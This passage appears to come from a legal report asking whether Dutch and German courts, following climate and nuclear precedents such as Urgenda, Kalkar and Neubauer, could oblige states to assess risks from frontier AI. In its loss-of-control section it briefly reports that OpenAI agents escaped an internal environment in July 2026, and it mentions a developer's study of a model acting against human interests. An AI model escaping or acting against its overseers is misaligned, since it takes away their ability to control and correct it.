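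The foundation would have to show some other benefit. Assessment could prevent misuse by people in the Netherlands, and the authorities could learn from it what to defend against. An assessment for the Dutch market would also serve every other market, since the model is the same. This last argument is attractive, but it would be stronger for a larger market.

The Netherlands does have unusual influence over the supply of advanced computer chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the state decides whether it may export those machines. A foundation might base its claim on the export licences to maximise the Dutch share of responsibility, but it would then be asking judges to direct foreign and security policy. That is a good reason to leave the licences out of the specimen claim.

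### What happened to a claim without a number

Urgenda won because the court could identify the minimum emissions cut the state had to make. In a later Dutch case, the court found a duty to cut emissions but could not determine by how much, and the claim failed.

In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie persuaded the Hague District Court to order the oil company Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 percent between 2019 and 2030. Most of those emissions come from customers burning the fuel Shell sells. On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order and dismissed every claim.

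It did so after agreeing with much of Milieudefensie's argument. The court held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, that Shell has its own duty to reduce emissions, and that obeying existing climate laws does not fully meet this duty (7.53 to 7.57). It also accepted that the world must cut emissions by 45 percent to limit warming to 1.5°C.

But 45 percent is a global average, and the court could not derive a reduction figure for one company from it. Shell, for example, sells no coal. If it supplies gas to a factory that used to burn coal, the emissions attributed to Shell go up, while total emissions may go down (7.75).

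The court then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas, but the experts disagreed. Even after Milieudefensie recalculated their estimates on a common basis, the required cuts ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas. The International Energy Agency had lowered its own figure for oil from around 35 to 28 percent in two years. The judges could have picked one of these numbers, but that would have turned a forecast into a binding standard, which the forecasters never intended (7.92).

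The Hague Court of Appeal did not let Milieudefensie use precaution to resolve uncertainty about the standard itself, because precaution deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an activity (7.95). That reasoning matters for any AI case built on Druzin and colleagues, because their argument might establish that the state must do something about AI but cannot establish how much.

Two other parts of the ruling would worry the foundation. The court found no threatened breach over the emissions from Shell's own operations, because Shell was already on course to cut them by more than Milieudefensie demanded. The state could similarly argue that there is nothing to order if most frontier developers already let outsiders test their models. The court also held that an order covering the fuel Shell resells would achieve nothing, since other traders would sell the same fuel. It rejected as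 too speculative the hope that an order would send a signal to other investors (7.109). That reasoning could weaken the argument that a Dutch assessment rule would improve models everywhere.

The Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026 and will decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its decision adequately, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Milieudefensie (2026) maintains that a specific percentage has a solid legal basis. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. A foundation planning an AI suit has good reason to wait for that judgment.

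Two differences favour the foundation. The appeal judges were reluctant to impose an uncertain standard on a private party, but the specimen claim is against a state, which owes human rights duties directly. The foundation also asks for a procedure, and a court can check whether an assessment took place without having to determine the right percentage.

### Looking for a yardstick

AI policy does not yet have an equivalent of the 25 to 40 percent range for emissions cuts, which was specific, backed by scientific authority and endorsed by governments for years.

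**Company thresholds.** The large developers publish safety frameworks that describe levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards they will adopt at each level. These are specific and fairly technical, but a court could understand them with expert help. However, each company writes its own framework and can change it. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Company thresholds are therefore less stable than the figures the court rejected in the Shell case, and using them would let the regulated companies define the state's duty.

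Commitments made at AI summits look most like those made at the climate conferences. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Ministers from the Netherlands and other countries said they would work towards shared thresholds in time for the next summit, but the declaration from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained none. The foundation can cite Seoul to show that the state thought thresholds necessary, but governments have not agreed on a threshold for it to cite.

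**The EU code of practice.** Independent experts drafted this code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it covers biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it must have outside evaluators test these models, with exceptions such as models similar to one already shown to be safe. This is very close to what the foundation wants. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It also lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

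**Limits on capability.** In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested defining the limit by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This would give judges a numerical standard, which they have lacked. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Because two leading developers disagree about the proposal, it is far from common ground.

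The foundation's best hope is to argue that common ground can be a shared practice and doesn't have to be a number. The EU code calls for independent testing, Britain and the United States assess models before or around their release, and a member of the UN panel lists independent scrutiny among the practices that aviation and medicine use to manage high-risk systems. A court could find that a careful state would at least require such scrutiny. The argument is reasonable but new. The Supreme Court reserved such findings for clear-cut cases, and in Urgenda it could rely on more than a decade of conferences.

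In practice, a rule that requires an assessment but sets no pass mark also allows a developer to release a model that does badly on it. Because the judges have no basis for choosing a pass mark, the foundation does not ask for one, which makes the order it seeks weaker.

### Making the state explain itself

Urgenda offers another route that depends less on a yardstick, because the state also had to justify its policy with evidence. On this point the Dutch Supreme Court quoted a European Court of Human Rights judgment about a polluting power plant in Georgia. The Georgian government lost that case after failing to produce any studies that had informed its policy, and the Dutch state lost in much the same way.

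The foundation could therefore ask what the state did after signing the Bletchley Declaration. It could ask whether anyone in the government has assessed what an AI-assisted attack would do to Dutch hospitals, and whether the state knows which models people in the Netherlands use and who has tested them. If the state has not studied these questions, it would have serious difficulty defending itself, whatever experts think about the risk of extinction.

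The state could respond that it relies on the AI Act and on the European Commission, which supervises the largest models, and that one European regulator can do this better than 27 national ones. It could add that it is strengthening cyber defence and preparing for pandemics. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument about adaptation to climate change because the state had not shown that dikes and similar measures could prevent the worst consequences (7.5.2). Good defences might prevent a larger share of the harm from AI, at least from cyberattacks. The state would probably win if it had thought this defence through and documented its reasoning.

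### Which steps hold

If a Dutch court heard the specimen claim today, the foundation would probably prove that the state knows of the danger. It would have a fair chance of proving a real and immediate risk from AI-assisted attacks, but probably would not prove such a risk of extinction. The state's duty to do "its part" would apply in a weaker form, because the foundation would have to prove that Dutch action helps, which in Urgenda followed from the physics of climate change.

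The claim is most likely to fail at the step from a general duty to a minimum standard. Independent testing is the only candidate standard with much support, and a cautious court would hesitate to call that support clear-cut. If the foundation got past this step, the state would still object that the order prescribes legislation with a particular content.

A narrower claim, that the state has not justified its present policy, is more likely to succeed. If it did, the state would have to explain publicly what it is doing about a danger it has acknowledged since 2023, though untested models could still enter the Dutch market.

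## The German duty to protect against risks of new technology

In Germany, a claim like Urgenda's would rest on the duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*), the German constitutional form of a positive obligation. The Constitutional Court derives this duty mainly from Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, which guarantees life and physical integrity. It first did so in a 1975 abortion judgment, and opponents of nuclear power soon relied on the duty in court. Their cases produced a rule, absent from the Urgenda judgment, for deciding which risks are so remote that citizens must accept them.

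### Kalkar and residual risk

In December 1972 the authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar on the Lower Rhine. This type of reactor runs on plutonium and produces more of it. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The first court dismissed the claim, but the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous reactor than the Atomic Energy Act contained. It referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

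In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The court ruled that parliament must make the crucial decisions itself when the state regulates fundamental rights, and that whether to allow nuclear energy is such a decision. But parliament had made that decision by passing the Act, and it could leave technical safety to the licensing authorities.

This rule is of limited help to an AI claimant. It requires a statute for far-reaching government steps, such as issuing the permit at Kalkar. Germany issues no permits for frontier models, so a claimant has no comparable act to challenge.

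The judges also approved of the Act's open-ended safety standard, which required reactor builders to take every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. This standard rises as knowledge grows, whereas the generally recognised technical rules that the Act could have used instead lag behind new developments. The court called this a dynamic protection of fundamental rights and thought that rigid rules would make people less safe. It added that parliament may have to re-examine its original decision if unexpected developments call it into question. That duty is probably the most useful part of Kalkar for an AI claimant, since frontier models change much faster than reactors.

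Nobody, however, can demand a reactor without any risk. The authorities may license a plant if, according to the current state of science and technology, serious damage is practically impossible, even though they cannot rule it out with absolute certainty. The risk beyond this threshold of "practical reason" is residual risk. It comes from the limits of human knowledge, and the court held that all citizens must bear it as a "socially adequate" burden. The more serious the possible consequences, the lower the probability of an accident must be.

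Lawrence (1989), in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, a study of residual risk in nuclear law, objects that the label "socially adequate" assumes a value judgment. The label does not explain how a risk to life fits into the system of fundamental rights, which allows only certain kinds of restriction. The objection is a good one, because a judge who calls a risk residual has decided that people must put up with it, and that decision cannot rest on physics alone.

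In practice, the rule mostly favoured the nuclear industry. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter 2013) reports that courts dismissed most of the lawsuits against nuclear plants, and that when a lower court did revoke a licence, a higher court usually reversed the decision. Lawsuits did not stop the Kalkar reactor either. It was built but never operated, because the government of North Rhine-Westphalia turned against plutonium technology and refused the final licence.

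Politicians also moved the threshold for the whole industry. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, describes how parliament voted 513 to 79 to speed up the end of nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. No court had ordered parliament to act. The government's ethics commission said that the risks had not changed, but that more people now saw them as real.

### The woman who feared the end of the world

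The closest German precedent for a claim about human extinction concerns the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by CERN, the European nuclear research organisation. Some physicists had suggested that colliding protons at energies no laboratory had yet reached might create miniature black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one could grow and destroy the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for a limit on the energy used.

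Most physicists saw no danger. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, and they pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm.

The woman failed in two administrative courts, and on 18 February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to take her case. Yet its order contains some of the most helpful sentences in German law for people who fear a catastrophe:

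- The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people could suffer serious harm, a recognisable tendency towards that harm is in principle enough (paragraph 12).
- By the state of science and technology, an event of "apocalyptic" scale must be practically impossible as a consequence of a scientific project (12).
- The state must take suitable precautions against a catastrophe if there is a comprehensible possibility of it that scientists discuss, or that experts at least cannot completely exclude. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop (13).
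- The authorities must use the available sources of knowledge and carry out a risk analysis with an expert assessment (14).

The complaint failed because the woman had not given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. A complainant must first show that a danger exists. Citing isolated warnings or demanding that the state disprove them is not enough (15, 23). She must address attempts to refute her theory, argue at an adequate technical level and avoid assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field (24). Her causal account must also be independently testable (25). The woman had relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline.

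The court held that the size of the feared harm did not justify relaxing these requirements (26). A more severe harm therefore lowers the probability that a complainant has to show, but she must still explain how the harm would come about. The judges distinguished the nuclear cases on this point. In those cases everyone agreed that radioactivity kills, and the parties disputed whether engineers could contain it, whereas the government denied that the collider posed any danger.

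Someone suing over AI should not rely too heavily on the sentences that favor claimants. A chamber of three judges wrote them and did not need them to reject the complaint, so a later court could depart from them fairly easily.

### How should judges treat such claims?

The judges in the collider case thought courts cannot settle a scientific controversy. The executive has to consider all tenable scientific findings, and a court only checks whether it has done so responsibly (19, 20). If an unrefuted theory were enough to stop an experiment, anyone could block research by inventing a theory that it would cause a disaster (25).

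In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), written about the same collider, the American legal scholar Eric Johnson argued that courts should take a more active role. He accepted that judges cannot check the physics, but thought they could examine how the safety assessment was produced, for example whether the assessors had an interest in the result or had needed to revise earlier assurances.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A scientific argument may show that a disaster is extremely unlikely, but the argument itself may be wrong. The overall probability has two parts:

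P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake. The chance that the argument is wrong and a disaster happens could then be far greater than one in a billion, and the estimate would be falsely reassuring.

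This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats such a figure as final. But a judge can't use it to estimate how likely the disaster is if the argument is flawed, and without some filter it would support claims about almost any imagined catastrophe. Requiring a coherent account is a reasonable filter. Johnson's questions would work well alongside it, especially for AI, where the companies that sell the models also carry out most of the safety assessments.

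### Why the climate claimants lost on this duty

A complainant who has shown a danger must still show that the state has done too little about it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Climate Change* (2021), usually known as Neubauer, explains why this is so hard (144 to 170).

In Neubauer, the judges readily accepted that the duty to protect covers climate change. The duty still applies even though Germany cannot stop global warming alone, and for that reason it also requires Germany to work for a solution at the international level (149). This reasoning fits AI better than Urgenda's carbon budget argument.

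But parliament chooses the strategy for protecting people, and the court finds a breach only in one of three situations (152):

1. The state has taken no precautions at all, or only manifestly unsuitable ones.
2. Its measures are completely inadequate for reaching the required level of protection.
3. Its measures fall significantly short of that level.

The climate law required emissions to fall at least 55 percent below 1990 levels by 2030 and aimed for climate neutrality by 2050. It passed the first test because it pursued neutrality, without which warming cannot stop. It passed the second because parliament was not relying only on adaptation measures such as flood defences and cooler cities.

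The complainants came closer to succeeding on the third test. They argued that only a limit of 1.5°C would protect life and health, while the law followed the Paris Agreement's looser target. The court replied that climate scientists had documented considerable uncertainty, which left parliament significant freedom to decide (162). The court added that even if the planned cuts led to 2°C of warming, adaptation might still protect people's health in Germany well enough (167). Two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52.2 percent by 2030, but the state still had time to make up the shortfall (169, 170).

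Uncertainty plays a different role here than in the collider order. Uncertainty about a catastrophe can help a complainant argue that the state must act at all, but it also gives parliament more room to decide how much to do. An AI claimant would face both effects. The court recognised a special duty of care under scientific uncertainty, but derived it from Article 20a of the Basic Law, which protects the natural foundations of life and has no counterpart for AI.

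The climate complainants won on another ground, the threat to their future freedom.

### What a complainant must know about existing law

Baden-Württemberg's police may secretly install software on a device to read encrypted messages. They can do this through a zero-day vulnerability, a security flaw that the product's developer does not know about. Four people and three organisations complained that this gives the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, which leaves everyone who uses the product exposed to criminals who find the same flaws.

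In *IT security vulnerabilities* (order of 8 June 2021), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted much of the complainants' argument. It held that the state must help protect computer systems from attacks by third parties. This general task becomes a specific duty when an authority knows of a flaw that the developer is unaware of, because such a flaw can do great damage and users cannot protect themselves. The law must then require the authority to weigh the risks and benefits of keeping the flaw secret, and to report it unless the benefits outweigh the risks.

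The court nevertheless dismissed the complaint as inadmissible. A complaint that parliament protects people too little must address all the relevant legislation and explain why it is not enough. The complainants had not properly discussed safeguards in the police law, rules on data protection assessments, a new cybersecurity law and a reporting procedure between authorities. Some of these rules took effect only after they had filed, but the court expected them to update their arguments. They should also have gone to the administrative courts first.

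This is a heavy burden for an AI claimant. A complaint about AI-aided attacks would have to cover at least the EU's AI Act, German cybersecurity law, criminal law and the controls on biological weapons, and some of these laws may change while the case is pending. The climate complainants had an easier task because parliament had put its overall policy into one general law, which they could challenge directly.

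### The triage order

Half a year later, a similar complaint succeeded. Eight people with disabilities feared that doctors would give them lower priority if the COVID-19 pandemic left too few intensive care beds. Parliament had passed many laws to prevent such shortages, but none on how to choose between patients if one occurred.

On 16 December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court held in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* that parliament had breached its duty to protect by not legislating. The court ordered parliament to act as soon as possible, but let it choose between rules about the medical decision itself and other safeguards.

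The duty in this case came from Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, which forbids the state to disadvantage people because of a disability and obliges it to protect them from such treatment by others. The threat to life made that duty more pressing, but the decision was not a general win for the right to life. The complainants belonged to a particularly vulnerable group and had pointed to a narrow gap in the statutes. Someone who sues over the risk of an AI catastrophe to the whole population has none of these advantages.

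Two parts of the reasoning still apply to AI. The complainants did not have to prove that any doctor had already treated them unfairly, only that the risk was "real and not just theoretical". The court also refused to rely on the guidelines that medical associations had written for such emergencies, because they were not binding and vague terms such as "frailty" could lead doctors to underestimate a disabled patient's chances. An AI claimant could make a similar argument about developers' voluntary safety frameworks.

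On 23 September 2025 the court declared parliament's response, the new triage rule, void because the federal parliament had no power to make it, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), an answer from the city's government to a parliamentary question. The rule also violated the occupational freedom of health care workers, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports. An AI law passed under court order might face a similar challenge, because the companies it restricts can also invoke occupational freedom.

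### AI on either side of the line

None of these cases concerned AI, so how to classify its risks is open to argument. German law on dangers has long weighed probability and severity together. Marburger (1981) noted that in technical safety law even a remote possibility of harm can in exceptional cases count as a danger. A fairly likely attack on a hospital and a much less likely pandemic could therefore both oblige the state to act.

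**AI-aided cyberattacks** are very hard to dismiss as residual risk. The Federal Constitutional Court already accepts that the state must help protect computer systems. The break-ins and test results of 2026 also make the hazard as undisputed as the hazard of radioactivity was.

The state's better defence is that the specific duty in the IT vulnerabilities order arose because the authorities themselves knew of a particular flaw. With frontier AI, the developer usually knows more about the danger than the state does. A claimant could answer that the state now knows enough about the general danger to have a duty to find out more.

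**AI-aided bioweapons.** Nobody doubts that a pathogen can kill large numbers of people, so this risk also resembles the nuclear cases. People disagree about how much a model would help an attacker. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make bioweapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. The companies' statements come close to the collider order's wording about a possibility that experts cannot completely exclude.

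However, neither company had firm proof that its model was that dangerous, and both added safeguards before release. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, produce the pathogen and spread it.

German courts sometimes treat a deliberate attack as a residual risk. In *Decommissioning and dismantling licence under atomic energy law* (2021), the Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) held that the authorities may do so for a targeted air crash on the buffer storage areas of a decommissioned nuclear plant. But this is a narrow setting, and the argument for calling an attack residual is weaker for a model that millions of people can use. AI-aided bioweapons probably pose more than a residual risk.

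**Loss of control** is the hardest case. The state would compare the claimant to the woman who feared black holes, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping control and every account of how one might do so depends on several uncertain steps. A catastrophe that has never happened has no observed frequency, but according to Kersten, the Constitutional Court thinks risk assessment depends largely on observing actual events and working out how often they occur.

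However, the comparison has serious weaknesses. Most physicists thought the black hole scenario was impossible, and even the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved it. By contrast, the heads of leading AI developers have warned of extinction, and researchers publish theories about loss of control and test parts of them in experiments. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a small real example of loss of control. The government also has no settled theory of AI, comparable to modern physics, from which it could conclude that the danger does not exist.

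A claimant who sets out a published mechanism, supports each step with evidence and answers the main objections could therefore meet the standard that the complainant in the collider case failed to meet. The claimant is more likely to meet it for a loss of control that causes many deaths than for human extinction, because extinction requires more steps that nobody can test.

### What developers' own estimates prove

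In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. If the director of a nuclear company had given that estimate for a reactor, no German authority could have classed the risk as residual.

But engineers can estimate a risk by calculating how often a pump or valve fails, whereas Amodei was giving a personal judgment about the future of a whole technology. A court would probably not treat his figure as a measurement, but it could treat it as evidence that a well-informed person with good commercial reasons to be reassuring does not consider the catastrophe practically impossible.

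Developers' formal assessments are more cautious. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might act against human interests on its own initiative and so contribute to a catastrophe. The company judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. The state would argue that citizens have to bear a very low risk. The claimant would reply that an event of apocalyptic scale must be practically impossible, and that "not completely negligible" does not meet that standard.

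The claimant's reading of the collider order is the better one. But the report covers only one model, and newer models have surpassed it, so the claimant would need current assessments.

### Has Germany done too little?

Even if all three risks lie above the line, the claimant would still have to pass the test from the climate decision. The claimant could not show that Germany has no protection, because the AI Act applies there and allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. This also makes it difficult to show that the existing rules are manifestly unsuitable.

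A state that prepared for AI-aided attacks only by strengthening its hospitals and computer networks might fail the second test, just as a state that only adapted to climate change would. Germany does more than that, so the claimant would have to argue that its measures fall significantly short. The climate complainants could compare the law with a temperature target that parliament had adopted, but parliament has set no comparable limit for AI risk. The disagreement among experts would give parliament even more discretion.

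The claimant could instead follow the triage complaint and target a narrow gap in the law. One possible gap concerns models that companies use internally before release, since the agents in the July 2026 incident escaped from an internal environment. If no binding rule covered such models, the claimant could argue that the state had taken no precautions against this particular danger. But the leading developers keep most of these models outside Germany, where a German law would have little effect.

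The most promising argument is probably that the government has not studied the danger properly. The government won the collider case because it had assessed the risk and the courts found no relevant scenario missing. If it could not produce a similar assessment for loss of control or AI-aided bioweapons, its position would be weaker than in the collider case.

Such a claim would work better against the government than against parliament. In Urgenda, the Dutch state lost largely because it could not justify its policy. In Neubauer, however, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to impose separate duties on parliament to investigate the facts or give reasons when legislating on climate (239 to 241). A German claimant might therefore persuade a court that the government must examine the risks of frontier AI, but still be unable to make parliament legislate on them.

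## Neubauer's protection of future freedom and irreversible AI outcomes

In Neubauer, the Federal Constitutional Court treated the prospect of severe restrictions on freedom after 2030 almost like a restriction already in force. That helped the complainants a great deal, because German judges examine restrictions of freedom much more strictly than failures to protect. People who fear irreversible harm from AI would want the same treatment, but the court's reasoning depends on features of climate change that AI may lack.

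### What the Climate Act left open

The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 set annual emission limits for sectors such as transport to meet its target of a 55 percent cut by 2030. It set no limits for the years after 2030 and only required the government to set them by ordinance in 2025. An earlier government plan had called for a cut of at least 70 percent by 2040, but parliament left that figure out of the Act.

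Four groups brought constitutional complaints. The complainants included children, residents of German islands, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. They relied mostly on the duty to protect, and only one group explicitly discussed later emission cuts as a threat to freedom in general. The Federal Constitutional Court examined that threat in all four cases anyway (paragraph 127).

### From a temperature to a carbon budget

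The court started from Article 20a of the Basic Law. It held that the state's duty to protect the natural foundations of life includes a duty to take climate action and eventually reach climate neutrality (198).

Article 20a mentions no temperature, so the court used the goal in the Climate Act to specify what the article requires. Parliament had based the act on the Paris Agreement, under which states try to limit warming to well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The court held that parliament remains bound by this goal unless it openly chooses a different one (208 to 213).

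A temperature limit implies a carbon budget. The IPCC estimated in 2018 that the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 67 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C. The figure for 2°C was 1,170 gigatonnes.

The German Advisory Council on the Environment chose a limit of 1.75°C and allotted Germany 1.1 percent of the global budget, equal to the country's share of the world's population. This left Germany 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 (219). That amount is plausible, since it lies between 4.6 and 12.9 gigatonnes, which are about 1.1 percent of the two global figures, and Germany had used some of its share by 2020.

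The Climate Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases until 2030, of which roughly 88 percent would be carbon dioxide. That gives:

7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide allowed until 2030

6.7 − 6.2 ≈ 0.5 gigatonnes left for all the years after that

The court put the remainder at less than 1 gigatonne, which would barely last another year at the emission levels expected for 2031 (231 to 233, 246). This estimate was too high, because the Act's figures left out land use, international aviation and shipping. Two of the complaints used a national budget of 3.465 gigatonnes, which Germany would have exhausted well before 2030.

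These numbers are imprecise. The IPCC thought that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 percent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two thirds of its whole budget. Because of this uncertainty, the court did not find that parliament had violated Article 20a itself (236, 237). But it noted that the true budget could be smaller than the estimate (228), so parliament could not ignore the figure.

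### How a later restriction becomes a present one

The court then had to explain why a shortage after 2030 violated anyone's rights in 2021. It reasoned as follows (184 to 187):

1. Nearly everything people do causes emissions, directly or indirectly. The Basic Law protects all of it, at least through the general freedom of action in Article 2(1).
2. Emissions are practically irreversible, because nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale.
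3. The constitution does not allow the state to let warming continue forever. As the budget runs out, the state must therefore forbid more and more of what people do.
4. A law that permits emissions today uses up the budget and brings these bans closer.

The court called this an advance interference-like effect, meaning that a present law makes severe restrictions of freedom practically unavoidable later. The state must justify such an effect now, because a complaint might be futile by the time the restrictions arrive (130). The effect is legal as well as physical, since the constitution will require the bans (187). In *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Mathias Hong compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where the driver must brake harder the longer he waits.

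How much freedom a restriction takes away depends on the alternatives people have when it takes effect. A ban on petrol cars affects drivers little if clean vehicles are common, but if clean vehicles are rare, people may lose their jobs (see 121 for a similar example). Having time to develop alternatives therefore protects freedom.

The court therefore applied proportionality, the rule that a burden on people's rights must be reasonable in relation to its purpose. One generation may not make few cuts itself, use up most of the budget and leave the next generation to make drastic cuts (192). The court said it could not tell whether the cuts after 2030 would be unreasonable (245 to 247). But it held, citing its Kalkar judgment, that a significant risk of this obliged parliament to take precautions (194).

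As a precaution, the court required a plan. If a transport company knows early that it can emit very little after a certain date, it has a reason to invest in other technology (249). The Climate Act did not provide this certainty. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the Act required the government to set new emission amounts only once, in 2025, and did not specify how far ahead they had to extend. The court also required Parliament to set the amounts itself, or at least the criteria for calculating them (259 to 265).

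In Kalkar, the court had praised open-ended safety standards because they keep up with technology. In Neubauer, it rejected this as a reason to leave the emission amounts to the government. The plan was meant to make new technology possible in the first place, and for that people needed to know what to expect.

The court required parliament to regulate the years after 2030, which parliament did within months, but it let the 55 percent target stand. The ruling therefore gives much more support to an order to plan ahead than to an order to adopt a particular level of protection.

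### Two conditions

The most thorough attempt to apply the theory outside climate law is Kirchhof's *Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung* (2022), a book that grew out of a legal opinion for an association of family businesses. Kirchhof finds two conditions in the ruling. The development must be essentially irreversible, so that the state cannot simply correct it later, and a budget must connect the present with the future, so that whatever people use now is unavailable later.

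Kirchhof adds a distinction that is very important for AI. Before 2021, people could generally challenge a future burden only if they knew that it would come and what it would look like. For example, they could challenge an increase in the broadcasting fee before it took effect. Under Neubauer, the form of the later restriction may be uncertain, but it must still be certain that there will be one.

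Kirchhof argues that the theory can apply beyond climate change because the court derived it from rights to freedom, not from Article 20a. His main example is social insurance. German workers pay for the pensions of current retirees, and he cites a forecast that the number of workers per pensioner will fall from 2.2 to 1.1 by 2040. If the state promises higher pensions or lowers contributions today, younger people will have to pay more later. He does not think the theory applies directly to public debt, even though debt can be measured precisely, because the rules that limit it mostly give individuals no rights.

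### Complaints that failed

The court has since applied the theory narrowly. In January 2022 it rejected eleven complaints, mostly by minors and young adults, about the climate laws of the German federal states or the lack of such laws. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022), an advance interference-like effect can arise only if a "roughly recognisable emissions budget" binds the legislature. Germany has such a budget, but no law divides it among the federal states. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Restmenge, keine Vorwirkung* ("no remaining quantity, no advance effect", 2022) comments on the order.

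The court added that complainants must normally challenge the total emissions a legislature allows, rather than a single law or omission. Hong reports that a later complaint demanding a motorway speed limit failed for this reason.

Kirchhof's idea about pensions also met resistance. On 26 January 2026 the court declined to hear the case of a student who objected to paying contributions without being able to expect equivalent benefits, according to Verfassungsblog's *Keine intertemporale Freiheitssicherung für den Sozialstaat* (2026). This is discouraging for an AI claimant, because pension experts can at least calculate how current promises affect future contributions, while nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI.

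Other cases could still widen the theory. The Deutscher Bundestag lists several complaints against a 2024 amendment to the Climate Act, including one by the group Deutsche Umwelthilfe that relies on intertemporal freedom. The court sought expert advice on four of them (Expertenrat für Klimafragen, *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden*, 2025). In a March filing, Germanwatch (2026) quotes a newer estimate that the world can emit only 130 more gigatonnes and keep an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, which is little more than three years of emissions at the 2024 rate. Another Germanwatch filing (2026) shows that at least one complaint was still pending in July.

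A complaint by the environmental group BUND (2025) about the loss of plant and animal species may be more relevant to AI, because biodiversity has no single budget either. The complaint cites research on planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much strain the Earth's natural systems can bear. If the court accepts these boundaries as a substitute for a budget, it will be easier to argue for other substitutes.

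### South Korea's ruling of August 2024

South Korea's Constitutional Court dealt with a very similar gap on 29 August 2024. The country planned to cut emissions by 40 percent from 2018 levels by 2030 and to become carbon neutral by 2050, but its climate law had no targets for 2031 to 2049. The judges unanimously held the omission unconstitutional. They left the 2030 target in place and gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to amend the law.

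The South Korean judges also objected that a law without interim targets shifts an excessive burden to the future. They found that the state had done too little to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and the burden-shifting helped to show that it had breached its duty to protect that right. The German court had instead treated burden-shifting as a threat to freedom, separate from the state's duty to protect.

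The Korean approach would suit an AI claimant better, since the claimant would not have to show that the state will later restrict anyone's freedom. But the judges still relied on an environmental right and on missing emissions targets, and AI law has no comparable right or set of numerical targets.

In November 2025 the South Korean government adopted a 2035 target of cutting emissions to 53 to 61 percent below 2018 levels. The target covers only part of the gap, and it is not the amendment that the court required.

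### Should other courts adopt the theory?

*The Intertemporal Guarantee of Freedom* (Gegenwart, 2023) argues that the European Court of Human Rights should adopt the German theory for climate cases. Applicants there usually have to show a threat to their life, health or home, and states have wide discretion over how to protect them. Under the German theory, applicants would only have to show that today's policy endangers their later use of freedom. Gegenwart thinks this would be easier to prove and would leave states less discretion. He also thinks it would be consistent with the court's earlier practice, since the court has always interpreted the Convention in the light of new problems.

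The proposal has had little success so far. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Strasbourg court relied on a positive obligation instead. The Convention also lacks a general freedom of action, so an applicant would have to name the rights that a later restriction would affect. A Dutch AI claimant, who has to rely on the Convention, would therefore find the theory harder to use than a German claimant would.

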